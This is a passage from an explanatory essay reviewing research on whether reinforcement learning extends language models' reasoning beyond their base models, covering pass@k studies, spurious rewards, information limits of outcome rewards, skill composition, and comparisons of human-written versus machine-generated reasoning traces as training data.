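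Distillation produced a different curve. A model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-Math-7B on R1's reasoning traces stayed well above its base model at every k tested. Yue and colleagues concluded that distillation brings in reasoning patterns from a stronger teacher, whereas reinforcement learning is confined to those the model already has.

Here imitation extended the set of problems a model could solve, and trial and error did not. This is almost the reverse of the argument that imitation imposes a limit and discovery removes it. But R1 had itself gone through extensive reinforcement learning, so the result doesn't show how much of what the model learned from R1 originally came from trial and error.

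Yue and colleagues compare this with Go, where self-play found strong new strategies. In their conference talk, they estimate that there are about 10⁷⁶⁸ possibilities in Go and 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ for a language model's answers. Pretraining makes the search feasible by making the model likely to produce sensible attempts, but it also keeps the model close to them, because most departures are nonsense and earn no reward.

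### Habits that were already there

Several studies cited by Yue and colleagues found base models stopping to check their work before any reinforcement learning. The same behavior in R1-Zero had looked like the discovery of a new way to think.

Gandhi and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's reasoning habits before reinforcement learning affect how much it improves. They gave a Qwen model and a Llama model, each with 3 billion parameters, identical reinforcement learning on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Qwen reached about 60% accuracy and Llama about 30%. Before training, Qwen already tended to check its work, back up after a dead end, set subgoals and work backwards from the target, while Llama rarely did. When the researchers first fine-tuned Llama on examples of these habits, it matched or exceeded Qwen after the same reinforcement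 learning. Examples that showed the habits but reached wrong answers worked about as well as examples with correct answers.

That is good evidence that imitation can determine how much a model gains from trial and error. It doesn't show that the habits must come from human text, since another language model wrote the examples.

*Spurious Rewards* (2025), by Shao and colleagues, seemed to show that the reward hardly mattered. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several kinds of reward and measured its accuracy on MATH500. Rewards for correct answers raised accuracy by 29.1 percentage points, rewards for wrong answers by 24.1, and random rewards by 21.4. Random rewards carry no information about which attempts were right, so any real improvement must have come from something the model could already do. The model often wrote short programs as part of its reasoning, without running them, and was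 more accurate when it did. Training raised the share of such solutions from 65% to over 90%. The researchers traced the effect of random rewards to GRPO's limit on the size of each update, which can favour text the model was already likely to produce.

The result does not generalize well, since random rewards did little for Llama or for OLMo, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu et al., 2025) also found signs that the Qwen models had seen the test problems during training. Given the first 60% of a MATH500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest word for word more than half the time. On newly generated arithmetic problems, which it couldn't have memorized, accurate rewards improved the model steadily and random ones did not. The random-reward experiment is therefore a strong reason for caution about this model's results on this test, but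 weak evidence about what models can learn from accurate rewards.

### How much a pass-or-fail mark can teach

The sceptical view also has an argument from information theory. In *Bits per sample*, Dwarkesh Patel compares a model that is shown the right answer with one that is only told whether its own answer was right. If the model gave the right answer a probability of p, seeing it conveys −log₂ p bits of information. A pass-or-fail mark conveys on average at most

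−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits, which can't exceed 1. Patel assumes for simplicity that the answer is one token long.

| Chance of being right | Shown the answer | Told pass or fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 16.6 bits | 0.0002 bits |
| 1 in 100 | 6.6 bits | 0.08 bits |
| 1 in 2 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 9 in 10 | 0.15 bits | 0.47 bits |

A right-or-wrong mark gives a model more information than the correct answer does only when the model is already right more than half the time. Patel thinks this explains why reinforcement learning appears to bring out latent abilities, because a pretrained model with no reasonable chance of success would have learned almost nothing from it.

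Real attempts are also long, so the model learns little per token. The philosopher Toby Ord, in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), estimates that a model gains up to about 3 bits per token for most of pretraining, but less than 1 bit per 10,000 tokens in reinforcement learning on long reasoning traces, and less than 1 bit per million on tasks that take an agent a million tokens. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) adds that those tokens take more computing time, because a model writes its attempts one token at a time but can process existing text in parallel.

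The correctness marks for the 5.3 million attempts in R1-Zero's whole run provided at most 5.3 million bits of information. At Ord's rate, that is about as much as 1.8 million tokens of pretraining text, or roughly fifteen novels. DeepSeek had pretrained the base model on 14.8 trillion tokens.

Such figures are upper limits on how much a model can learn about the verifier's verdicts, but they don't measure how useful that learning is. Ord acknowledges that much of the information in pretraining text concerns details like the exact wording of a hasty forum comment. Patel likewise says the bits from reinforcement learning are fewer but more valuable, because they concern whether the model can do the task.

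AlphaGo Zero shows that the ceiling on information from outcomes doesn't by itself cap ability. Its 4.9 million games gave it at most 4.9 million bits about who won, fewer than R1-Zero received, yet it reached superhuman level at Go. It learned the rest from its search, which supplied detailed training targets for every move. A language model trained only on scores for its final answers has no comparable source of detail, so it learns slowly. This slowness comes from the training method rather than from trial and error in general.

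In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, Patel argues that imitation and reinforcement learning are continuous and complementary. He describes next-token prediction as reinforcement learning in which each episode lasts one token and the reward depends on how well the model predicted it. He accepts that this rewards predicting people rather than being right, but he thinks the more useful question is whether a model of people helps a system start learning from real results. Developers have used reinforcement learning to train models to gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which he argues they couldn't have done starting from random weights.

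Patel borrows a comparison from Sutskever, who likened pretraining data to fossil fuel. People couldn't have gone straight from water wheels to solar panels, so fossil fuel was useful even though it would run out. Patel thinks a method that needs no human data will probably exist one day and outperform the systems of its time, but he doesn't think that makes human data a dead end now. His position is consistent with most of the sceptics' evidence about where models start, but not with their conclusion that this limits how far models can go.

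### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Pass@k counts an attempt as correct if its final answer is correct, so lucky guesses can inflate scores at high k. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Random guessing would get 23% of the problems right within 256 attempts and 64% within 1,024. A base model can guess much better than that, since it can often tell roughly how large an answer should be.

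Yue and colleagues checked whether lucky guesses could explain the result. A program is unlikely to pass every test by luck, and the curves crossed on programming problems too. On AIME 2024, they removed 12 of the 30 problems because the base model could occasionally answer them without reasoning, and the curves for the remaining 18 looked similar. They also read solutions to the problems that each model solved less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME, the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6.

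Judging a solution by eye is difficult, however. One AIME problem asks how many residents of a town own all four of certain items. The base model's solution, which Yue and colleagues print as a correct example, twice notices an impossible result and starts again before reaching the right answer, 73. Along the way it adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, and later adds 437 and 468 to get 805 instead of 905. The method is sound and the model does reflect on its work, but the answer is right partly by luck, because the two errors cancel out.

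Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that such cases explain much of the crossing. They propose a stricter measure, CoT-pass@k, which counts an attempt only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. They compared the DAPO model with its base, Qwen2.5-32B, using a separate 8-billion-parameter language model to judge the reasoning, and confirmed the judge's reliability with manual checks. By this measure, the trained model led at every k up to 1,024.

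They also offer a proof that outcome rewards favour sound reasoning, even though the verifier looks only at the answer. Let α be the chance that sound reasoning reaches the right answer, β the chance that unsound reasoning does, and c the share of attempts with sound reasoning. For large groups, the average GRPO weights are

sound reasoning: (1 − c)(α − β) / σ

unsound reasoning: −c(α − β) / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If α is 0.9, β is 0.2 and a tenth of the attempts are sound, the average weights are +1.42 and −0.16. An unsound attempt that happens to reach the right answer still gets a positive weight, but unsound attempts lose out on average.

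The proof assumes that α is greater than β. If a shortcut reaches the right answer more often than careful reasoning does, training will reinforce the shortcut. The proof also assumes that some of the model's initial attempts are sound, so it describes how training strengthens reasoning the model can already produce. This is close to what Yue and colleagues say reinforcement learning does.

The measurements are a more serious challenge to them, but the results depend on the judge. Wen and colleagues used a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces as the judge, and it may score the fuller explanations that reinforcement learning encourages higher than a base model's terse ones. Human graders who didn't know which model wrote each solution could check this.

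### Training for longer

Many of the models in the Tsinghua experiments had trained for a few hundred steps on mathematics alone. Nvidia's *ProRL* (2025) tested whether longer and more varied training would change the result. Nvidia trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. It periodically replaced the reference model used in the drift penalty, as DeepSeek did with R1-Zero.

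First-attempt accuracy rose by 14.7 percentage points in mathematics, 13.9 in programming and 54.8 on logic puzzles. The trained model solved some puzzles that the starting model failed to solve even with 256 attempts, the most tested. At high k, pass@k rose most where the starting model had been weakest, but it fell on some mathematics tests, as in the Tsinghua experiments.

Other results are similarly mixed. Wen and colleagues cite a team that measured statistically significant gains in pass@k for k up to 1,024, with a lasting lead on recent programming problems. They suggest that base models are less likely to guess correctly on new and difficult tests.

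A model may fail a problem 256 times even if solving it requires no new idea. *Tsinghua paper does RL really incentivize reasoning capacity*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes the example of a task that takes 20 correct steps in a row. If the base model gets each step right half the time, it completes the task about once in a million attempts. If training raises its success on each step to 99%, it completes the task 82% of the time. Its chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) rises from almost zero to almost certain, although it could already perform every step before training.

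Whether that counts as a new ability depends partly on the definition. The base model could never have completed the task in practice, and a user would notice the difference. But as someone replied in the same discussion, if this is all training does, progress still reaches a ceiling, though a much higher one. Greater reliability would let a model complete longer chains of known steps, but it wouldn't add any steps the model had no chance of taking.

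### Learning to combine skills

A series of known steps can be a new method if nobody has combined them before. So it matters whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills or only to perform them reliably.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues, in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), tested this with functions that alter strings of letters, which they invented so that the model would not have seen them in pretraining. They first taught a model each function separately, then applied reinforcement learning to problems that fed one function's output into another. The model learned to solve these problems and also solved ones with deeper nesting than any in its training. Reinforcement learning on single functions did not produce this ability.

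*Select and Improve* (2026) reports a conflicting result from chains of algebra problems in which each answer feeds into the next. When fine-tuning had included some two-part chains, reinforcement learning greatly improved performance on chains of three to five parts. When it hadn't, reinforcement learning brought no improvement, even though the model could solve each part separately. The researchers conclude that outcome rewards extend a model's ability to combine steps but don't create it.

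The need for early successes may explain the difference. Yuan and colleagues trained on problems with two functions, which a model that has learned both might occasionally solve by luck. *Select and Improve* trained its models on chains of at least three parts, where a lucky success is much less likely.

Other studies also find that models need practice combining skills. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models separately on each skill in a pair of mathematical skills. The models often solved more than 69% of the problems on each skill, but usually failed when a problem required both. On problems that called for a new kind of strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) finds that training on combined tasks also improves the separate skills, but training on separate skills may not be enough for combined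 tasks.

When models do get that practice, the benefits can be large. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined existing mathematics problems so that the answer to one became part of the next. It trained models on two-part problems, tested them on three-part ones, and compared the results with those of ordinary reinforcement learning.

| Model size (parameters) | Ordinary training | Training on two-part problems |
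|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 40% | 69% |
| 8 billion | 46% | 74% |
| 14 billion | 70% | 80% |
| 30 billion | 58% | 78% |

These scores are averages over eight attempts, so they measure reliability rather than what a model can solve at all. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) examines the structure of solutions to Countdown problems by drawing each one as a tree whose branches are smaller calculations. After reinforcement learning, models solved problems with more numbers than they had practised on and used tree shapes that had not appeared in training. They learned shallow, balanced trees before deep, lopsided ones, and certain lopsided shapes remained difficult throughout. Pass@k would not have revealed any of this, because it measures only whether an attempt succeeded.

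Together, these experiments undermine the claim that outcome rewards only make a model repeat solutions it learned by imitation. They support the weaker claim that imitation supplies the individual skills, and perhaps a little experience combining them, and that the model then learns further combinations by trial and error. But the tasks are artificial, and people decided which skills to combine, whereas a model working on an open problem in mathematics would have to work that out itself.

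### Help at the edge of a model's ability

Cai and colleagues designed a curriculum to move that edge. They gave each model 256 attempts at every training problem to find those it solved rarely or never. They chose 10 problems from each group, fine-tuned the model on a stronger teacher's worked solutions to them, and then trained it with GRPO on problems in a suitable difficulty range. They ran this cycle three times on each of five models and tested the models on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500.

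Curriculum training raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. Counting each model separately, the base models failed to solve 538 problems within 256 attempts, and the curriculum models solved 226 of those. The curriculum models failed on 350 problems in all, so these must include 38 that their base models had solved.

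The ordinary training runs are a partial replication of the Tsinghua experiments, and their results varied widely, so narrowing is common but not universal. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-8B's pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 12% to 37%, slightly more than the curriculum did, but lowered Llama 3.1's pass@256 on AIME 2024 from 53% to 37%.

Some of the starting scores are hard to believe. The distilled model DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B solved none of the AIME 2024 problems on the first attempt in these tests, but DeepSeek reports a score of 86%. A tight length limit or a strict answer format could explain the gap. If so, part of the improvement may have come from learning to finish an answer in the expected form.

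The curriculum doesn't show what trial and error can achieve alone either, because the teacher's solutions are demonstrations. Cai and colleagues compared the full method with the base models and with ordinary reinforcement learning, but not with fine-tuning on the teacher's solutions alone. Their results fit Yue and colleagues' finding about distillation at least as well as they contradict the finding about outcome rewards. The results also suggest that a small number of demonstrations is enough, since each round used only 20 problems.

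### Tests on larger models

Most of this evidence comes from models with at most 32 billion parameters, because outside researchers can afford to train them and can download their base models. In their talk at the NeurIPS conference in late 2025, Yue and colleagues described a preliminary test of Magistral Medium, a larger reasoning model from the French company Mistral that they considered close to the frontier at the time. They said their conclusion held.

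They restricted that conclusion to then-current methods and openly available models. They also suggested ways past the limit, such as larger and more varied training, feedback on intermediate steps, and agents that use tools and learn from the results. Leading companies have since scaled up several of these. No comparable test of a leading 2026 model appears to have been published, and outsiders can't run one on models such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5 because the companies don't release the base versions.

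### What pass@k can and can't establish

A language model gives every token a nonzero probability, so at temperature 1 it has some chance of writing any text. With unlimited attempts, every model would solve every problem that has a written solution. A claim that a problem is beyond a model's ability therefore only makes sense for a stated number of attempts. Yue and colleagues recognise this and defend their choice of k, the number of attempts per problem, as one that developers could realistically run.

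The curves can cross even when training has only made some solutions rare, not eliminated them. In the two-problem example, suppose that training leaves the second problem with a success rate of one in a thousand instead of zero. The trained model's pass@256 is then 61%, far below the base model's 99.7%, but with 5,000 attempts per problem it would almost always solve both.

The sampling procedure can also remove solutions. Yue and colleagues used a common setting that, at each step, keeps only the most probable tokens that together make up 95% of the probability. If training raises the probability of a model's most probable first token from 90% to 96%, this setting discards every alternative, even though the alternatives still have a combined probability of 4%. This cut-off may cause some of the measured narrowing, and repeating the test without it could check this.

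High-k results still show that, given enough attempts, the base model could already solve many of the problems that the trained model solves on its first attempt, at least for the models and methods of 2025. They also matter when answers are easy to check, because a user can then draw a thousand attempts and keep the one that passes. Without such a check, the user cannot tell the base model's rare successes from its failures, so the trained model is much more useful.

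The sceptics' result does not establish a human cap, because it compares a trained model with its base model rather than with people. Even if outcome rewards could never take a model beyond what its base model can reach in 1,000 attempts, human ability would be the limit only if none of those attempts could surpass what people can do. An imitator can already outperform its demonstrators by combining what different people know, and one attempt in a thousand might combine it in a way nobody has tried. Training that made such attempts common would count as mere sharpening in a pass@k experiment, but it could still produce results beyond those of anyone who wrote the training text.

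## Does machine-found reasoning teach better than human-written reasoning?

In the Tsinghua experiments, training a model to imitate DeepSeek-R1's traces extended the range of problems it could solve, but imitating human-written solutions may not have the same effect. Researchers compare the two by fine-tuning one copy of a model on human solutions and another on machine-found solutions, then giving both copies the same test. In the best-known comparisons, the models trained on machine-found solutions have scored higher, once by a wide margin. The reason is harder to establish, because the two kinds of solution differ in wording, length and how much of the thinking they record, as well as in method.

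### Models that learn from their own solutions

The Self-Taught Reasoner, or STaR, was an early attempt to teach a model to reason with very few human explanations. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, ten worked examples and 9,741 multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, such as where you put your grapes just before checking out. They then trained it by expert iteration, keeping those of its explanations that led to right answers.

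GPT-J got 60.0% right after fine-tuning on the answers alone. STaR raised this to 68.8%, and to 72.5% when the model also wrote justifications for the correct answers to questions it had missed. GPT-3, which was about 30 times larger, scored 73.0% after fine-tuning on the answers.

These experiments did not include a model fine-tuned on human explanations, so they can't show whether human or machine explanations teach better. Zelikman and colleagues asked 20 crowdworkers to rank explanations of the same answers, and they were 74% more likely to prefer STaR's explanations to human-written ones. But the human explanations came from a crowdsourced dataset. The researchers thought the result reflected how hard it is to get good explanations from people, and did not believe the model explained things at a human level.

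In 2023 Singh and colleagues directly compared human-written and machine-generated solutions as training text for Google's PaLM 2 models. They used 7,500 competition problems from MATH and 2,342 introductory programming problems from the APPS collection. They fine-tuned some models on human solutions and trained others by expert iteration, sampling 32 solutions to each mathematics problem and 64 to each programming problem. They kept at most ten correct solutions per problem so that the easy problems didn't dominate.

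In both subjects, the models did substantially better after training on their own solutions than after training on human ones. This was especially true of PaLM 2-L, the largest, which solved 41.9% of the MATH test problems after three rounds. However, the comparison was unfair because the human data typically had only one solution per problem, while the model's data could include several. The researchers therefore took about 5,000 MATH problems that the model had solved at least once and trained on exactly one solution to each. Training on the model's own solutions still worked better than training on human ones, but the advantage was smaller.

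This control leaves out the roughly 2,500 problems the model hadn't solved. Human solutions may be most useful for those problems, because the model had no correct solutions of its own to learn from.

Singh and colleagues' gains shrank quickly over repeated rounds. PaLM 2-L's score on MATH rose only from 41% after the second round to 41.9% after the third, and on APPS a second round made the models worse. Performance on the training problems kept rising, so the researchers suspect overfitting, meaning the models had adapted too closely to a small set of problems. Repeating the rounds still helped somewhat on MATH, where a single round with three times as many solutions reached only 40.3%.

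### Why a model might prefer its own style

Singh and colleagues suggest that a model's own solutions may teach better because they resemble what it would have written anyway. The loss in fine-tuning gives one reason to think so. For each token in a written solution, training pushes up the token's raw score in proportion to

push = 1 − p(token)

where p is the probability the model already gave that token. An expected token gets a small push and a surprising one gets a large push, whether or not it matters to the argument.

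Suppose a solution has 100 tokens, and five of them carry the key idea, each with a probability of 0.3. Those five receive a total push of 3.5. If the other 95 are in the model's own style and each has a probability of 0.95, they receive 4.75, so the key idea gets 42% of the total push. If a person wrote the other 95 in an unfamiliar style and each has a probability of 0.5, they receive 47.5. The key idea's share falls to 7%, and most of the training goes toward imitating that person's style.

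Some evidence suggests that familiarity isn't the whole explanation. Singh and colleagues found that the smaller PaLM 2-S did better when fine-tuned on PaLM 2-L's solutions, one per problem, than on human solutions. With several of PaLM 2-L's solutions per problem, it also did better than it had with its own. The researchers think this is because PaLM 2-L had solved more of the training problems. They also mention later work by Agarwal and colleagues, who found that model-written examples can work better than human ones even when they appear only in a prompt. Prompting doesn't change the model's weights, so the calculation above can't explain that result.

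### Fifty problems in four styles

The human solutions in collections like MATH are mostly finished write-ups, which show little of how anyone found them. In *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*, Du, Kisačanin and colleagues (2025) gave human-written reasoning a fairer test. They asked volunteers who had competed in mathematics, and were now college students, professors and engineers, to solve 50 problems from an online forum. The problems ranged roughly from AIME to USA Mathematical Olympiad level.

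In the first version, the volunteers described their thinking in great detail and were told not to imitate reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1. The second version divided each solution into labelled stages, with "But wait..." marking a mistake or an obstacle. The third added a stage for trying simple special cases, a strategy that teachers often use with students.

For the fourth version, the researchers rearranged each solution to follow the order in which someone might have discovered it, because they had noticed that people often state a conclusion before the steps that support it. For example, a person might say that a triangle is equilateral and then prove it. A model would be more likely to find that two of the angles are equal, and then that the third equals them, before concluding that the triangle is equilateral.

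The researchers fine-tuned Alibaba's base model Qwen2.5-32B on each version and tested it on 256 problems from two American contests, AIME and HMMT. They also fine-tuned it on 50 traces by QwQ-32B-Preview, Alibaba's reasoning model. QwQ had made 512 attempts at each of the volunteers' problems, and the researchers picked one with the right answer. The other comparisons used an ordinary Qwen model's solutions and a larger mathematics model that doesn't write long reasoning traces.

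| Training text for Qwen2.5-32B | Accuracy per attempt (pass@1) | Accuracy of a vote among 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 50 human solutions, first version | 5.5% | 15.2% |
| Second version (labelled stages) | 5.0% | 13.3% |
| Third version (special cases) | 3.9% | 10.9% |
| Fourth version (order of discovery) | 4.5% | 13.3% |
| Fourth version, edited by a model following instructions | 7.8% | 18.0% |
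| Fourth version, edited by a model that also saw examples | 10.0% | 15.6% |
| 2,499 solutions from an ordinary Qwen model | 12.3% | 14.8% |
| 50 traces from QwQ | 19.3% | 33.6% |
| *For comparison: Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct* | 11.7% | 16.1% |

Per attempt, the model trained on QwQ's traces was right at least three times as often as any model trained on unedited human solutions. None of the three rewrites improved on the first version. The human solutions compare better under the vote, where the first version comes close to the larger model's 16.1%. A model trained on that version could find a fair number of right answers but was very unreliable.

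The experiment somewhat favored QwQ's traces, because Du and colleagues tried several training settings on those traces and then used the best ones for every model. With a learning rate ten times higher, the model trained on QwQ's traces scored 6.5%, and with one ten times lower it scored 8.5%. Both scores are much closer to those of the human-trained models than to the 19.3% it scored with the chosen settings. The models trained on human solutions might also have scored higher with settings chosen for them, so the true gap could be smaller than the table shows.

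### Which explanations survive

Du and colleagues varied QwQ's traces to find out what made them effective. The human solutions weren't too short, since they averaged about 2,700 to 3,200 tokens and a set of QwQ traces averaging 2,400 still gave 19.7%. Mistakes in the human solutions can't explain the gap either, because 50 QwQ traces with wrong final answers gave 21.2%. Phrases such as "but wait" weren't essential, since the score was 18.7% after the researchers deleted the ten most common ones.

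The number of examples doesn't explain the gap by itself, because 20 traces from QwQ were enough to reach 17.1%. The model also didn't need a wide range of problems, since five traces for each of ten problems gave 21.2%. But these experiments only show that a small sample is enough when the traces come from QwQ. The same number may be too few when several people write the solutions in different ways, because the model has to learn what those solutions have in common.

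Du and colleagues suspect that the variety of human styles was part of the problem, and their edited versions give this some support. When a language model rewrote the fourth version in a more uniform style, the score rose from 4.5% to as much as 10.0%. But the editing also made the text more like a Qwen model's own writing and, in the more successful case, cut its average length from about 3,200 tokens to 1,400, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of uniformity. Using solutions written by one person would test this more cleanly.

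Familiarity may also explain part of the gap, but not all of it. An ordinary Qwen model presumably writes in a style that Qwen2.5-32B can easily predict. Training on its solutions raised accuracy to 12.3%, well above the result with human solutions, although there were about 50 times as many of them. With only 50 of QwQ's traces, accuracy was another 7 points higher. Both sources were Qwen models with 32 billion parameters, so the additional gain probably came from how QwQ worked through problems.

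This suggests that the search itself was missing from the other texts. The researchers prompted the ordinary Qwen model to question itself, try different approaches and correct its mistakes. They also had it add such passages to finished solutions, in one case by inserting errors from a failed attempt and then correcting them. None of this raised the score above 12.4%. Adding signs of doubt to a solution evidently doesn't reproduce whatever the student learned from QwQ.

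The human solutions had a similar weakness, because the volunteers produced the later versions by revising solutions they had already completed, reconstructing the search afterwards. A record of a real search includes ideas that looked promising but failed, and the solver's reasons for abandoning them. Psychologists have long studied problem-solving by having people think aloud while they work. Training on transcripts of such sessions, with the failed attempts left in, would test this explanation more directly. The transcripts would still miss some thinking, such as when a geometer sees from a diagram that an approach won't work.

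Qwen2.5-32B may also have encountered similar reasoning in pretraining, in which case QwQ's traces elicited a method it had already learned. None of the variations tests this. Twenty examples can't teach much mathematics, so the model must already have had most of the knowledge it needed. But the same traces did little for the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, which were probably trained on much of the same text, so earlier exposure wasn't enough by itself. Repeating the experiment on a model whose training text predates reasoning models would help show whether earlier exposure matters.

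### The missing inner monologue

OpenAI's researchers faced the same shortage of recorded thinking before they released o1, the company's first reasoning model, in September 2024. In *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), an OpenAI talk given the following month, Giambattista Parascandolo recalled that asking a model to think step by step improved its answers but wasn't robust. He said that longer thought processes were hard to find in existing text because "people don't really write down their inner monologue anywhere". OpenAI instead used reinforcement learning to have the model develop its own way of reasoning.

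In the o1 launch video, subtitled by VoiceTube, another member of the team said that an obvious way to teach a model to reason is to have people write out their thought processes and train the model on them. Surprisingly, the researcher said, a model did even better when it used reinforcement learning to generate and refine its own chains of thought. The video gives no figures and no details about who wrote the human examples or how many there were.

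OpenAI also compared imitating people with reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, whereas Du and colleagues' models all learned by imitating their training text. Reinforcement learning lets a model learn from its own mistakes, so it could work better even if the human examples were excellent teaching material.

In *Life lessons from reinforcement learning*, Jason Wei suggests that machine-found reasoning may teach a model better because the model's strengths differ from people's. He thinks imitation is useful for getting a model to succeed at least occasionally, but that the model should then learn only from its own attempts. He compares this to football, where a weaker player who copies someone who keeps the ball through strength will never match the original. Wei treats it as well accepted that reinforcement learning beats fine-tuning on human-written reasoning for mathematical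 word problems, but his post contains no measurements.

Some of o1's results suggest that its strengths differed from people's. At the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students, it got half the credit on a problem that most contestants found very hard but made very little progress on one that they found easy, according to Lightman in Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*.

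While preparing for the contest, the model had also kept solving one practice problem by a strange method. Lightman thought it hadn't learned the standard method and had tried others until one worked, so he didn't see this as a stroke of genius. A method found this way may suit a model with gaps in its knowledge but be no use to a person who knows the easier one.

### Strategies that people designed and strategies that o3 learned

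OpenAI later compared the scores of human-designed and learned methods, though for competing in programming contests rather than producing training text. IOI contestants may make 50 submissions per problem, but a model can write thousands of programs in the time allowed, so it needs a way to choose which to submit. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes two approaches.

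People designed the selection procedure for o1-ioi, a version of o1 with further reinforcement learning on programming. The model wrote 10,000 programs for each subtask and other programs to generate test inputs. Software ran the candidates on these inputs and grouped those that gave identical outputs. It ranked the groups partly by a learned measure of quality and partly by how often their programs failed tests. It then submitted programs from the highest-ranked groups, starting with the hardest subtasks. The developers had tuned the penalties in the ranking on problems from earlier years.

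OpenAI trained the later model o3 with more reinforcement learning and gave it no such procedure. OpenAI sampled 1,024 answers to each problem and submitted the 50 on which o3 had used the most computation.

| System | Rating on the contest site Codeforces | IOI 2024 score with 50 submissions per problem |
|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi without its selection procedure | 1807 | 156 (submissions chosen at random) |
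| o1-ioi with its selection procedure | 2214 | 213 |
| o3 | 2724 | 396 |

A gold medal at the IOI required about 360 of 600 points. OpenAI concluded that o3's learned strategies made the hand-designed ones unnecessary.

However, the scores don't separate the effects of the strategies from differences between the models. OpenAI trained o3 for longer, and the version tested on the IOI was also trained on newer data. OpenAI didn't report how o3 performed with o1-ioi's procedure, which might have raised its score too. When o1-ioi was allowed to submit 10,000 programs per problem instead of the organizers' limit, it scored 362, just above the gold threshold. So o1-ioi could write gold-standard programs, but its procedure often failed to select them. The table doesn't show how much of o3's advantage came from writing better programs and how much from recognizing them.

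o3 also learned a strategy that human competitors have long used, called stress testing. When a solution was difficult to check, it often wrote a second program that tried every possibility, which was too slow to submit but simple enough to trust. It then ran both programs on small inputs and looked for differences. Reinforcement learning may have led o3 to rediscover this method, or may have made a habit of something it had read about in pretraining. Either way, training taught o3 to use it without a person telling it when to do so.

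Developers have continued to design selection procedures for reasoning models. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) combined OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b with a procedure much like o1-ioi's, which generates many programs, groups them by behaviour, ranks the groups and submits programs from each in turn. The combination reached gold-medal level at IOI 2025. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) describes a system that is fine-tuned on machine-written reasoning, then trained with reinforcement learning, and that uses a designed procedure to refine its programs during the contest. Learned strategies may be able to replace designed ones in a strong model, but developers still find it worthwhile to use both.

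### Traces that teach well can be hard to read

If the best teaching traces were simply clearer explanations, people should find them easy to follow. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, found the opposite. They fine-tuned four small Llama and Qwen models on questions about which events overlapped in time. The training text contained one of four kinds of reasoning:

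- DeepSeek-R1's original traces
- short summaries of those traces by GPT-4o-mini
- explanations of R1's answers, also by GPT-4o-mini
- correct steps produced by a fixed algorithm that picked out the relevant facts.

R1's original traces gave the highest accuracy in three of the four models, and the algorithm's correct steps were among the least effective. The researchers recruited 25 people to rate each kind of reasoning on a five-point scale. R1's traces averaged about 3.4 on measures such as predictability and ease of understanding, while the algorithm's steps scored between 4.6 and 4.9. Readers found R1's traces much more demanding, giving them 4.65 for mental effort compared with less than 3 for the other kinds.

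R1's traces were hard to follow partly because they were long and wordy, so this result does not mean that R1 reasons in a superior way that people can't grasp. People reading an explanation usually want the relevant facts without the detours, but a model learning to answer new questions may benefit from the detours because they show how to find those facts. Longer traces also give a student model more text to learn from and teach it to use more computation before it answers. The summaries had to be shorter than 100 words, which removed both advantages.

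Software produced all four kinds of text, so the study can't rank machine reasoning against human reasoning. Its result is still relevant to studies that compare the two. People usually write solutions for other people to read, and if making reasoning readable removes what a model needs, a good human solution could be poor training text.

### Better methods or better teaching material

In these experiments, language models learned more from machine-found reasoning than from human-written reasoning, but this doesn't show that the machines had better methods. AlphaGo Zero's victories did show this for Go, because the programs played each other. A fine-tuning experiment measures how much another model learns from each text, and a weaker reasoner can still write the text that teaches more.

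The strongest evidence that QwQ's advantage lay in method is its 7-point lead over the solutions of the ordinary Qwen model, which are roughly similar in style. But the traces seem to teach a model to try an approach, check it and give it up if it fails. Good human problem-solvers do this too, though their written solutions seldom show it. QwQ's traces may therefore have been more effective because they recorded a familiar way of working more fully. Traces with wrong answers also worked, which fits this explanation because they can't have taught the model better solutions to those problems.

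DeepSeek's demonstrations for R1 support the same conclusion, since R1-Zero's reasoning still taught a model well when presented in a more human style. To help settle the question, researchers could try the reverse experiment. They could record skilled people solving problems, have a model rewrite the transcripts in the student's usual style while keeping every failed attempt, and choose the training settings separately for each kind of text. If a student still learned more from QwQ, the case that its method is better would be much stronger.

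The low scores of the human-trained models also do not show that imitation stops at human level. The volunteers were experienced competitors who had solved all 50 problems, and they would almost certainly have got far more than 5% of the test right. The models did not acquire most of the skill behind the solutions, so they scored too low for the volunteers' ability to have been the limit.

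## Have machines found methods that people did not have?

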